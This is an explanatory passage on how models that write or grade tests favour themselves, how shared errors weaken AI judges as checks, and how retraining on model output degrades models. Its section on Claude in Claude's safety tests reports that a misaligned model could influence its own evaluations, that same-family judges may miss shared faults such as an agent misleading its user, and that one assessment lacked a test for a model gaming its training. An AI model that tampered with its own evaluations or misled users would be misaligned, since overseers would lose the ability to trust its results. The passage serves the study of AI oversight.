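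A model-written test can still be useful when the models under test differ widely in ability. All three tests put three weaker open models in the same order and gave each a similar average rank, except that GPT's test placed the last, Qwen3-32B, somewhat lower than the other two did. A company could probably rely on such a test to screen out weak models, but it could not use one to choose between two leading models, because a small bias can reverse the order of two close models, just as a small copied share can reverse the order of two good sources.

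### Favouritism or poor judgement

A model that judges answers may pick its own over another model's because its own are better. Researchers therefore look at cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right. If the judge still picks its own answer, the cause may be bias, or the judge may have been unable to solve the question and so unable to tell which answer was correct.

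Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations with what they call an evaluator quality baseline. It works in three steps:

1. Find a question that the judge answered wrongly and a rival answered correctly, and measure how likely the judge is to vote for its own wrong answer.
2. Replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model, and measure how likely the judge is to vote for that one.
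3. Subtract the second probability from the first. The remainder is the extra support the judge gives to an answer because it is its own.

They applied this to experiments from four earlier papers, covering nine datasets and 16 models. Before the correction, the judges voted for their own wrong answers between 15% and 68% of the time. In maths, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, did so 48% of the time, but it was just as likely to vote for another model's wrong answer. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model from the same family, voted for its own wrong answers 54% of the time, and 20 percentage points of that remained after the correction. That estimate comes from only 20 questions, but larger models showed more self-preference on other tasks too.

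The paper's abstract and introduction give incompatible accounts of its main figure, 89.6%. In the abstract, it is the share of the self-preference covered by results that remain statistically significant, but in the introduction it is the share accounted for by poor judgement, which would leave about a tenth. The detailed results support the introduction. They list 54 combinations of model and task, and the average reduction is 89.6% without the four on news summaries.

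That number slightly overstates the effect of the correction, because in some cases the judge preferred the other model's wrong answer, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%. If those cases are capped at 100%, the average is about 85%. Most of what earlier studies measured as self-preference was therefore poor judgement, but self-preference remained significant in 28 of the 54 combinations.

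Poor judgement can still give the judge an unfair advantage. Suppose a judge and a rival each answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong, including four questions that both get wrong. The judge accepts every correct answer. It also rejects every wrong answer to the questions it got right itself, but accepts half of the wrong answers to the questions it got wrong, whoever wrote them. It therefore accepts 10 of its own 20 mistakes but only 2 of its rival's, and gives itself 90 and the rival 82, although the two are equally accurate. The baseline would show no favouritism, because the judge treats both models alike on the questions they both got wrong. The judge leads because all of its own mistakes are on the questions it is worst at judging.

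This is why a clean result from Roytburg and colleagues' test does not make a model a fair or independent judge of itself, even though it rules out special treatment.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, looked for favouritism in ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To remove any recognisable writing style, they had each model pick 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences instead of writing its own. Each model did this 30 times. Every model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing whose they were.

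Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. Some of them had chosen well, since the other judges also scored their selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. This reduced the average advantage to 0.003 points. The advantage was 0.18 points with those two judges included, but a further analysis of all ten, which let the effect vary between judges, also found no significant self-preference.

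The bias returned when Chae and colleagues told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Scores were about 0.4 points higher with the first label, regardless of who had made the selection, and all ten judges scored selections higher with that label. Developers can remove this bias by hiding the author's name, but this wouldn't remove the advantage in the 90-to-82 example, which doesn't depend on telling the judge who wrote the answer.

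### When errors in the answer key cancel out

An answer key written by a model will contain some errors. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, by Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026), presents 57,750 engineering questions with reference answers, all written by OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, checked a random tenth of them. Naser and colleagues argue that errors in the reference answers affect all models equally, so they may distort the scores but not the rankings.

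Whether this is true depends on how often each model repeats the key's errors. Let *e* be the share of reference answers that are wrong. A model's score is then

(1 − *e*) × (its accuracy where the key is right) + *e* × (the share of the key's errors it repeats).

If every model repeats the same share of the errors, the second part is the same for all of them and the ranking does not change. The ranking also stays the same if the models repeat different shares but differ enough in accuracy.

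Errors in an answer key can change how models rank if the model that wrote the key repeats more of them than other models do. Suppose 5% of the key is wrong. Where the key is right, the model that wrote it scores 80% and another model scores 81%. The first model repeats 40% of the key's errors, because it tends to make the same mistakes each time, and the second repeats 10%. Repeated errors are marked correct, so the worse model ranks first, with 78.0% overall against 77.5%.

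In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to repeat their own errors. They had seven models write tests in maths and language understanding. On average, a model's score relative to the average of all seven was 0.103 higher on its own maths test than on one written by people, and 0.058 higher in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues attribute about 67% of the advantage in maths and 80% in language understanding to wrong answers in the answer keys, and the rest to subject matter and style. These shares are approximate because the three effects, measured separately, add up to more than the total.

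As a remedy, the same paper proposes that the models pool their topics, reword each other's questions and see each other's answers before deciding on the answer key. The tests that agree best with the whole collection are then given more weight. The method raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. It should work less well where the models share errors, because tests containing those errors would agree with each other and gain weight.

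GPT-5 Mini wrote the questions for the engineering benchmark, and the tested model most likely to repeat its errors is GPT-5, the larger model in the same family. GPT-5 ranked first of seven models, scoring 4.48 out of 5, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 (4.31) and DeepSeek V3.1 (4.30). Naser and colleagues state that the question writer, the tested models and the judges share no training pipeline, but OpenAI made GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 and one of the three judges.

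The judge from OpenAI probably did not decide the result. The other two came from Anthropic and Mistral, and Naser and colleagues report that the ranking stayed the same whichever judge they used. But all three judges were given GPT-5 Mini's reference answers, so changing the judge doesn't test whether those answers are correct.

Naser and colleagues estimate that at most 1.7% of the reference answers are seriously wrong. If so, those errors can't explain all of GPT-5's 0.17-point lead over Claude. Scores run from 1 to 5, so a flawed item can separate two models by at most 4 points, and flaws in 1.7% of the items can change the average gap by at most 0.07. To produce the whole lead, at least 4% of the items would need flaws that favour GPT-5, and probably many more, since few items would separate the two models by the full 4 points.

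Naser and colleagues arrived at 1.7% by counting the questions on which the leading models scored 3 or less. They reasoned that good models would disagree with a false reference answer and lose marks. But if the leading models make the same mistake as the reference answer, they score well and the error goes unnoticed. The method therefore misses the errors that would help GPT-5, and the true rate could be higher than 1.7%. GPT-5 may well deserve first place, but these results can't establish that. Naser and colleagues plan to have experts check a subset of the answers, which would provide a clean sample.

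A model's existing reputation can also shape a test. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write templates for questions about data that change over time, such as heart recordings and share prices. The system tries each template on several models and permanently discards it if the weaker models do better than the stronger ones. Questions that produce this result are often faulty, so the filter is sensible, but it also discards sound questions on which a supposedly weaker model really is better. Ranking models on the remaining questions will therefore tend to confirm the ranking used to select them.

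### A test that leaked into the models

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark to fail in 2026, failed for the opposite reason. It consists of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of each problem and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI introduced the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed the problems, and developers routinely reported their models' scores on it.

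In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark's problems and solutions are public, so models had seen some of them in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns per problem questioning its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce details of some original solutions. Claude, for example, recalled a programmer's comment word for word.

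This is benchmark leakage, since no model had written the problems or the answers. OpenAI recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of leakage. New questions do not prevent self-bias, though. In Xu and colleagues' study, the three models wrote new texts, and each still came first on its own tests.

OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the hidden tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the solutions should struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Anthropic was still reporting results on the benchmark in May 2026, alongside results on SWE-bench Pro.

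The audit also shows why repairing a test can bias it. OpenAI wanted to know why models still failed, so it looked only at problems that o3 often failed. Tests that reject good solutions turn up among those problems. Tests that accept bad solutions make a problem look solved, so most of them would be outside the audit.

Suppose a model truly solves 350 of 500 problems, but the tests wrongly reject 25 of its correct solutions and wrongly accept 25 incorrect ones. Its score is 70%, which happens to be right. If someone then repairs only the tests behind its failures, the score rises to 75%, although the model is no better and every repair was correct. A person can make this mistake as easily as a model, and a model debugging its own evaluation will make it if its developers ask it to investigate only the failures.

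### Claude in Claude's safety tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, states that the company used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic recognises that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could influence the tests meant to measure it. The company also warns that staff in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

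Anthropic judged that the risk from Opus 4.6 was not significant, for two reasons. It thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the tests that found nothing may have run on software that Opus 4.6 had helped to repair. Anthropic also had other evidence, from outside testers and from staff who used the model. But it doesn't say how many repairs the model made or how many of them a person checked, and a reader would need both numbers to judge the risk.

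Anthropic also has earlier Claude models do much of the judging, because there are thousands of test conversations, too many for people to read. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), the previous model, Opus 4.7, summarised the new model's training transcripts and scored how well it followed Anthropic's written principles. A version of Opus 4.7 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, also took part in about 2,600 automated audit sessions. Mythos Preview then reviewed a draft of the assessment and pointed out that it included no test for a model gaming its own training.

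Critics object that models from the same family, with similar training, may overlook the same faults, so their agreement could reflect their similarities more than the new model's safety. Anthropic accepts that the judge's biases may affect the scores, but argues, based on a test of self-preference, that the effect is small.

The Opus 4.6 card describes an earlier version of that test. The judges read records of an AI agent's work and scored its safety from 0 to 10. Some records included unacceptable actions, such as misleading the user. Anthropic sometimes told the judges that the agent was Claude and sometimes that it was another company's model, but the records came from a model that was not among the judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were measurably more lenient when told that the agent was Claude. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points.

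This is good evidence that the label has little effect on the larger models' judgments. It doesn't address the critics' main worry, which is that a judge may miss faults it shares with the model it is judging, even if the label has no effect. To test this, Anthropic could have people and other companies' models score a random sample of the same records, and see whether Claude judges miss more of the faults in Claude's work than in other models' work.

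Anthropic ran most of Opus 4.8's evaluations itself, though the UK government's AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs also tested the model. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside organisations more access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

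Outside evaluators help most with repairing the tests, because an outsider with access to the software can examine changes that a hurried employee accepted. They help less if the company decides what they examine. OpenAI's assessors, for example, work within an agreed scope and may not record faults outside it. Evaluators' methods also matter, because an outside evaluator who has Claude read thousands of Claude's transcripts will still miss whatever a Claude judge misses.

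## Agreement between different sources as a check

A reader who doubts a record can check it against a second source. Someone checking Grok might ask Gemini, and a company that graded a benchmark with its own model might have another developer's model regrade it. If the two sources agree, their answer is more likely to be right, but agreement is weaker evidence the more often they make the same mistakes.

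### What a second opinion adds

Suppose two sources answer yes/no questions and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They agree on 68% of questions, and when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (64 ÷ 68).

Now suppose that on half the questions, both sources take their answer from the same website, which is also right 80% of the time. Both are then right on 72% of questions and wrong on 12%, so when they agree, they are right 86% of the time. If they take every answer from the website, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, the same as either source alone.

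| Answers taken from the website | Sources agree | Right when they agree | One source's mistakes that the other contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 94% | 80% |
| Half | 84% | 86% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The more answers the sources take from a common origin, the more often they agree and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. A checker who doesn't know about the website could easily take the extra agreement as stronger evidence. Two independent sources that were each right 91% of the time would also agree on 84% of questions, but the answers they agreed on would be right 99% of the time instead of 86%.

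The usual measure of this overlap is the correlation between the two sources' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both sources err on exactly the same questions. In the example, it equals the share of answers taken from the website. If each source has an error rate of *p* and the correlation is *ρ*, both are wrong on a fraction *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*) of the questions. This formula holds whatever causes the errors to coincide, so two sources that have had no contact can still be poor checks on each other.

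### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if models picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random.

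Agreement is normally better evidence on questions with more than two possible answers than on yes/no questions. With four options, two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time would be right on 98% of the answers they agree on. If their errors instead had a correlation of 0.5, and they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong, they would be right on 91% of those answers.

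Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two, so someone who consulted both would have thought they were getting two independent opinions.

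Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Like Cohen's kappa, their measure counts only agreement beyond chance, which here is the agreement two independent models of the same accuracy would show. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. Both studies used models that are now old, so the trend may have changed.

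These shared errors affect grading even when no model grades its own work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%).

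*Correlated Errors* found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. A judge accepts mistakes it would have made itself and marks correct answers wrong when they conflict with its own. A weak judge is therefore a particularly poor check on a stronger model.

### Larger panels and different developers

One possible remedy is to ask more models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had also labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

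The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), converts this correlation, *ρ*, into the number of independent votes that *n* judges are worth. For these nine judges, the number is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In three further tests, the best model beat the panel, but identifying that model required knowing the right answers.

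Agreement was still somewhat informative. The majority was right 91% of the time when all nine judges agreed, but only 63% of the time when at least one dissented. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, a panel of 21 judges was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still did better than any of its judges alone.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the nine models. That comparison favours people because it treats their majority answer as the truth, so any mistake most of them made counted as correct.

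Another remedy is to choose models from different developers. In Kohli's panel this made little difference, and Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the idea on 15 models with public weights. They had pairs of models judge whether the same claims were true, as a simple version of one AI overseeing another. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

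With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The gain was small because two fallible models will accept some of the same false claims by chance. In the example where both sources are right 80% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 raises the accuracy of agreed answers from 88% to 89%. Increasing both sources' accuracy to 85% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, raises the accuracy of agreed answers to 92%.

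Gorbett and colleagues also looked at the written answers, after adjusting for some models' tendency to answer yes. For a typical pair of models, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both judged true were false, depending on which of three datasets was used. On a fourth dataset, of simple factual statements, the figure was below 3%. They caution that errors may overlap more when one model checks text that another wrote, which they did not test.

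A checker can catch some of these errors without knowing the answers by asking each model two opposite questions, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that says yes to both is wrong about one of them, and if two models both do so, they share an error. On the three harder datasets, this method alone proved that at least 2% to 11% of the jointly accepted claims were false. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent with each other. The models' answers can therefore set a minimum for the shared error, but no useful maximum.

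### Forecasts by models and people

A person seems to be a more independent check on an AI model than another model is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether models' errors had spread to human forecasters. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) gave probabilities for 568 yes/no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

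Those numbers overstate how much the models have in common. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. Because two forecasters face the same outcome on each question, their errors move together even if their forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the questions turn out yes and two people pick forecasts independently at random, averaging 50% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.96. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

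To test whether people had absorbed such errors, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but this could be because both were moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. We can therefore infer little from the result about people who trust a chatbot more than themselves.

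Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models were too confident that the answer would be yes. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were already similar, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but with so few subject areas the change could easily be due to chance. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, a person can share a model's mistake without having used the model, because both learned it from the same books and newspapers.

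### Two cases of doubtful agreement

For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour and then collected 2,500 of their answers to ordinary requests. Three AI judges each rated all the answers except those from their own developer's models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

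One of the five traits was responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request. Models that described themselves as responsive tended to get higher ratings from the AI judges, with a correlation of 0.53, but the correlation with human ratings was only 0.18. A developer who checked the questionnaire against AI judges alone would have concluded that it worked fairly well. The correlation with the AI judges remained after Contreras adjusted for the length and formatting of the answers, so neither explains the difference.

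Contreras calls this result suggestive, not established. It appeared on only one of five traits, and the statistical test did not account for the number of traits tested. Noise in the human ratings also lowers any correlation with them, but correcting for it raised the 0.18 only to 0.26. The judges' responsiveness ratings correlated at 0.59 with the human ones, so the judges did not simply ignore what people saw. But they may have shared a notion of a good assistant with the models they rated, and the agreement among judges that developers often rely on would not have revealed this.

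In the other case, *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues had nine AI models rate how far generative AI could speed up 44 kinds of task in 25 groups of British occupations. They then compared the ratings with a survey that asked workers whether they used AI at work. Workers in jobs with higher ratings were more likely to say they did.

Henseke and colleagues explain why this match could mislead. They treat each rating as the sum of four parts: the task's true exposure to AI, a bias common to all the models, a bias particular to one model, and noise. Averaging over nine models reduces the last two but not the common bias. The averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a bias common to all nine models would count towards that figure as if it were true exposure.

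The survey removes the common bias only if workers don't share it. Suppose news coverage often describes AI as good at solving problems. Models trained on that coverage may overrate problem-solving tasks, and workers who have read it may be quicker to call their problem-solving software AI than their grammar checker, even if both use the same technology. The ratings would then match the survey partly because the news influenced both.

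Nobody knows whether the link between Henseke and colleagues' ratings and reported AI use partly reflects a bias common to both. The link shrank by about a third when the researchers added nine existing measures of jobs' exposure to AI and automation to their analysis, some of them based on human ratings. It did not disappear, so their ratings contain some information that the existing measures lack. That information could still include the common bias, because workers reported their own AI use.

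A record of what people asked Claude to do is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what workers call AI. Tasks with higher ratings accounted for more of the recorded conversations. Even this check may not be fully independent, since the newer models could have learned from reports of how people were using AI.

### How much agreement is too much?

Two students who have never met will both fail the hardest questions in an exam, but it would be odd to conclude that they think alike. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) apply this objection to research on AI models in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, arguing that claims that models agree too much depend on how much agreement the researcher expects from independent models, and on which models and questions they include. Garg also co-wrote *Correlated Errors*, whose findings the newer paper re-examines.

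Jo and colleagues reanalyzed that study's two leaderboards, estimating each question's difficulty as well as each model's ability. Accounting for difficulty greatly reduced the unexplained correlation between models on both leaderboards, and some strong positive correlations became slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues had to estimate question difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the unexplained correlation almost vanished, because any question that those models all missed counted as hard. It reappeared when they added other companies' models that could answer some of those questions. The method is therefore least able to detect shared errors when all the models share them. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

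Jo and colleagues reach different conclusions about the two leaderboards. On the one with 71 models in the original study, they can't tell whether the models err independently on hard questions or are too similar for the method to show otherwise. On the larger one, the models form two clusters that correspond to who built them and how, rather than to overall accuracy or strengths in particular subjects, so they conclude that some of the similarity there is real.

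Kohli's study partly avoids the problem because it measured difficulty by how much the 100 human labellers disagreed, not by how often models failed. This measure explained only 7% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges, or 14% with a finer scale. But a sentence that people find easy may be hard for every model. Jo and colleagues say a researcher has to make and defend choices like whether to count that as difficulty or as a shared weakness.

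The dispute matters less to someone who only wants to know how far to trust an agreed answer. Suppose the two 80% sources share no origin, but half the questions are easy and both sources always get those right, while each gets 60% of the hard ones right. Both are then right on 68% of all questions and both wrong on 8%, so their agreed answers are right 89% of the time, not 94%. A baseline that accounts for difficulty would show no excess agreement, but a checker who relied on the 94% figure would still be overconfident. On the hard questions alone, agreed answers are right only 69% of the time.

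The objection therefore doesn't affect the counts of wrong answers among those the sources agreed on. The nine judges in Kohli's panel were wrong on 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts, whatever the cause, provided that the human majority was right. The objection does undermine any inference from such counts that the sources share an origin or had similar training.

The cause still affects what to do next. If the questions are merely difficult, asking more sources helps. With nine independent sources that are each right 60% of the time, the majority answer is right 73% of the time. If all nine copied their answers from the same website, the majority answer would be right only 60% of the time.

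## Repeated rounds of retraining and trust

A model's answers can influence a record more than once. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. Users form opinions with a chatbot's help, and its developer may train the next version on what those users write. An error that does little harm at first can grow over repeated rounds of training.

### A model trained on its own output

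In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that when each model learns from data its predecessor generated, the models gradually lose information about the original data. The researchers call this model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, and later the output may bear little resemblance to the original data.

To see the mechanism, suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people and fits a bell curve to them. The researcher then discards the measurements, draws 100 artificial heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process. Fitting each curve requires the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The researcher has to calculate it from the sample's own mean, and the sampled heights are, on average, slightly closer to that than to the true mean. With 100 heights,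 this makes the variance 1% too low on average. The same error occurs in every round, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original value.

Dividing the sum of the squared distances by 99 instead of 100 corrects the average variance, and Shumailov and colleagues use this version in their theorem. The variance still shrinks towards zero eventually. After 100 rounds, it has fallen to about 36% of its starting value in a typical run, while a few runs grow wide enough to keep the average constant. The centre of the curve also drifts, because nothing pulls it back towards the real heights.

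Rare cases are also easily lost through random sampling. A claim that appears in one of every 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000. If the claim is absent and the next model learns only from that sample, later rounds can't recover it.

To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small model from Meta on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a replacement for the whole collection, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process for several generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, performance fell only slightly.

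### What happens if the original data stay

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't throw away their old data. They compared two ways of repeatedly retraining models. In one, each model's output replaces the previous training data. In the other, the output joins a growing collection that still includes the original data.

They worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The table shows errors as multiples of the first model's error, assuming that every round contributes the same amount of data.

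| Model | Error if new data replace old | Error if data accumulate | Share of accumulated data that models wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2nd | 2 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 10th | 10 | 1.55 | 90% |
| 100th | 100 | 1.63 | 99% |

When data accumulate, the tenth batch makes up a tenth of the collection, so its noise shifts the result a tenth as far as the first batch's did and adds a hundredth as much to the squared error. Relative to the first batch's contribution, the total squared error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

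Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models trained on children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. Error rose when the models' own stories replaced the originals, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the earlier ones. The larger collection alone did not explain this, since models trained on equally large collections without the originals still got worse. The result was weaker for programs that generate pictures of faces. Their error still rose slowly as data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

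### Which case fits real training

Real training looks more like accumulation than replacement. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight different definitions of model collapse. Under some, any increase in error is collapse, while under others the error has to grow without limit, so two researchers can disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. In the 2023 version of Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, for example, the error levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

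Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error, because developers keep old data, add new human text and filter what they collect. They expect models to lose some rare cases, but can't say how many or how fast. Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper on accumulating data, so their assessment of it is not independent. *Collapse or Thrive*, which comes from largely the same group, found that replacing all real data led to collapse in all three settings it tested. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also lists accumulation among the known ways to limit the damage.

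Synthetic data can harm a model without causing it to collapse. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) starts from an earlier result called strong model collapse, in which even a small share of synthetic data stops a model from improving beyond a certain point, however much data its developer adds. This is compatible with the limit of 1.64, which bounds the error but doesn't guarantee that it keeps falling. The paper also identifies conditions under which including a stage of training on synthetic data produces a better model than training on the real data alone.

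Developers add much of the synthetic data in current training deliberately. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that synthetic data makes up about 13% of the training mix for one of its two language models, supplementing ordinary sources by rephrasing them or filling gaps. Developers know where that text came from, but they know much less about AI text that reaches them through encyclopedias and other websites. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that existing remedies assume that developers control the loop, know which model wrote the text, or have labels showing which answers are correct.

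Damage can also be uneven. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) studied models that learn to follow instructions from examples that other models wrote. The synthetic examples strengthened the models' strong skills and weakened their weak ones, so a model's average score could stay the same while its weak skills got worse.

### A polluted test can hide the damage

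Shumailov, Gerstgrasser and their colleagues could see the damage because they tested every model on the original kind of data. A developer who tests on the latest data may miss it.

Suppose the bell curve's centre has not moved after 100 rounds, when its variance is 37% of the original. Only 0.1% of the heights it generates are more than two of the original standard deviations from the original mean, compared with 4.6% of the real heights. Log loss, a common score for such models, is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the test items. The narrowed curve's log loss on heights from its own pool is 0.50 lower than the first curve's on the real heights, because narrower data are easier to predict. On the real heights, its log loss is 0.36 higher than the first curve's, so the model has become worse even though its score on the polluted test has improved.

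Accumulation protects training but doesn't solve this problem. In the table, the tenth model's error is only 1.55 times the first model's, but earlier models wrote 90% of the collection. A test drawn at random from the collection would mostly measure how well the tenth model agrees with its predecessors. In the copying formula, *c* rises each round unless someone sets the test data aside before the first model contributes. The original data are therefore useful for testing as well as training, but only if the developer keeps some of them out of the training set.

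The closest experiment to this situation is Song, Cai and Zhao's *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026). They had models write programs, selected 5,000 in each round, and trained the models on them. In some runs the model itself filtered the programs, and in others fixed checks did, such as whether a program compiled. On outside benchmarks, the models ended up worse than they started in every version of the loop. In the clearest failure of self-review, the model's approval of its own programs rose while its benchmark scores fell.

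An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 600 are correct, and accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the faulty ones. It accepts 660 programs, 82% of them correct. After several rounds of retraining, only 400 of its 1,000 programs are correct, but it accepts 98% of both the correct and the faulty ones. It now accepts 980 programs, 40% of them correct. A manager who watched only the acceptance rate would see it rise from 66% to 98%.

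Song, Cai and Zhao also prove that a review that accepts all of a model's output equally has no effect on what the next model learns. Fixed checks don't loosen as the model gets worse. In the experiment, they kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline, but they didn't stop it, because a program can compile and still solve the wrong problem. The experiment was harsher than commercial training because the loop had no new human code and the main model was small, with 1.1 billion parameters.

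### Engineers whose models check their own data

Some engineers already use models to check training data. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. One of the engineers interviewed works on self-driving cars, where people label road markings in three-dimensional laser scans. An automatic check can't detect a misplaced marking, and there are too many scans for people to check them all. So the engineer's team trains a model on the labels, runs it on the same data, and looks for scans where the model's output differs greatly from the label. People then redo those labels before the next round of training.

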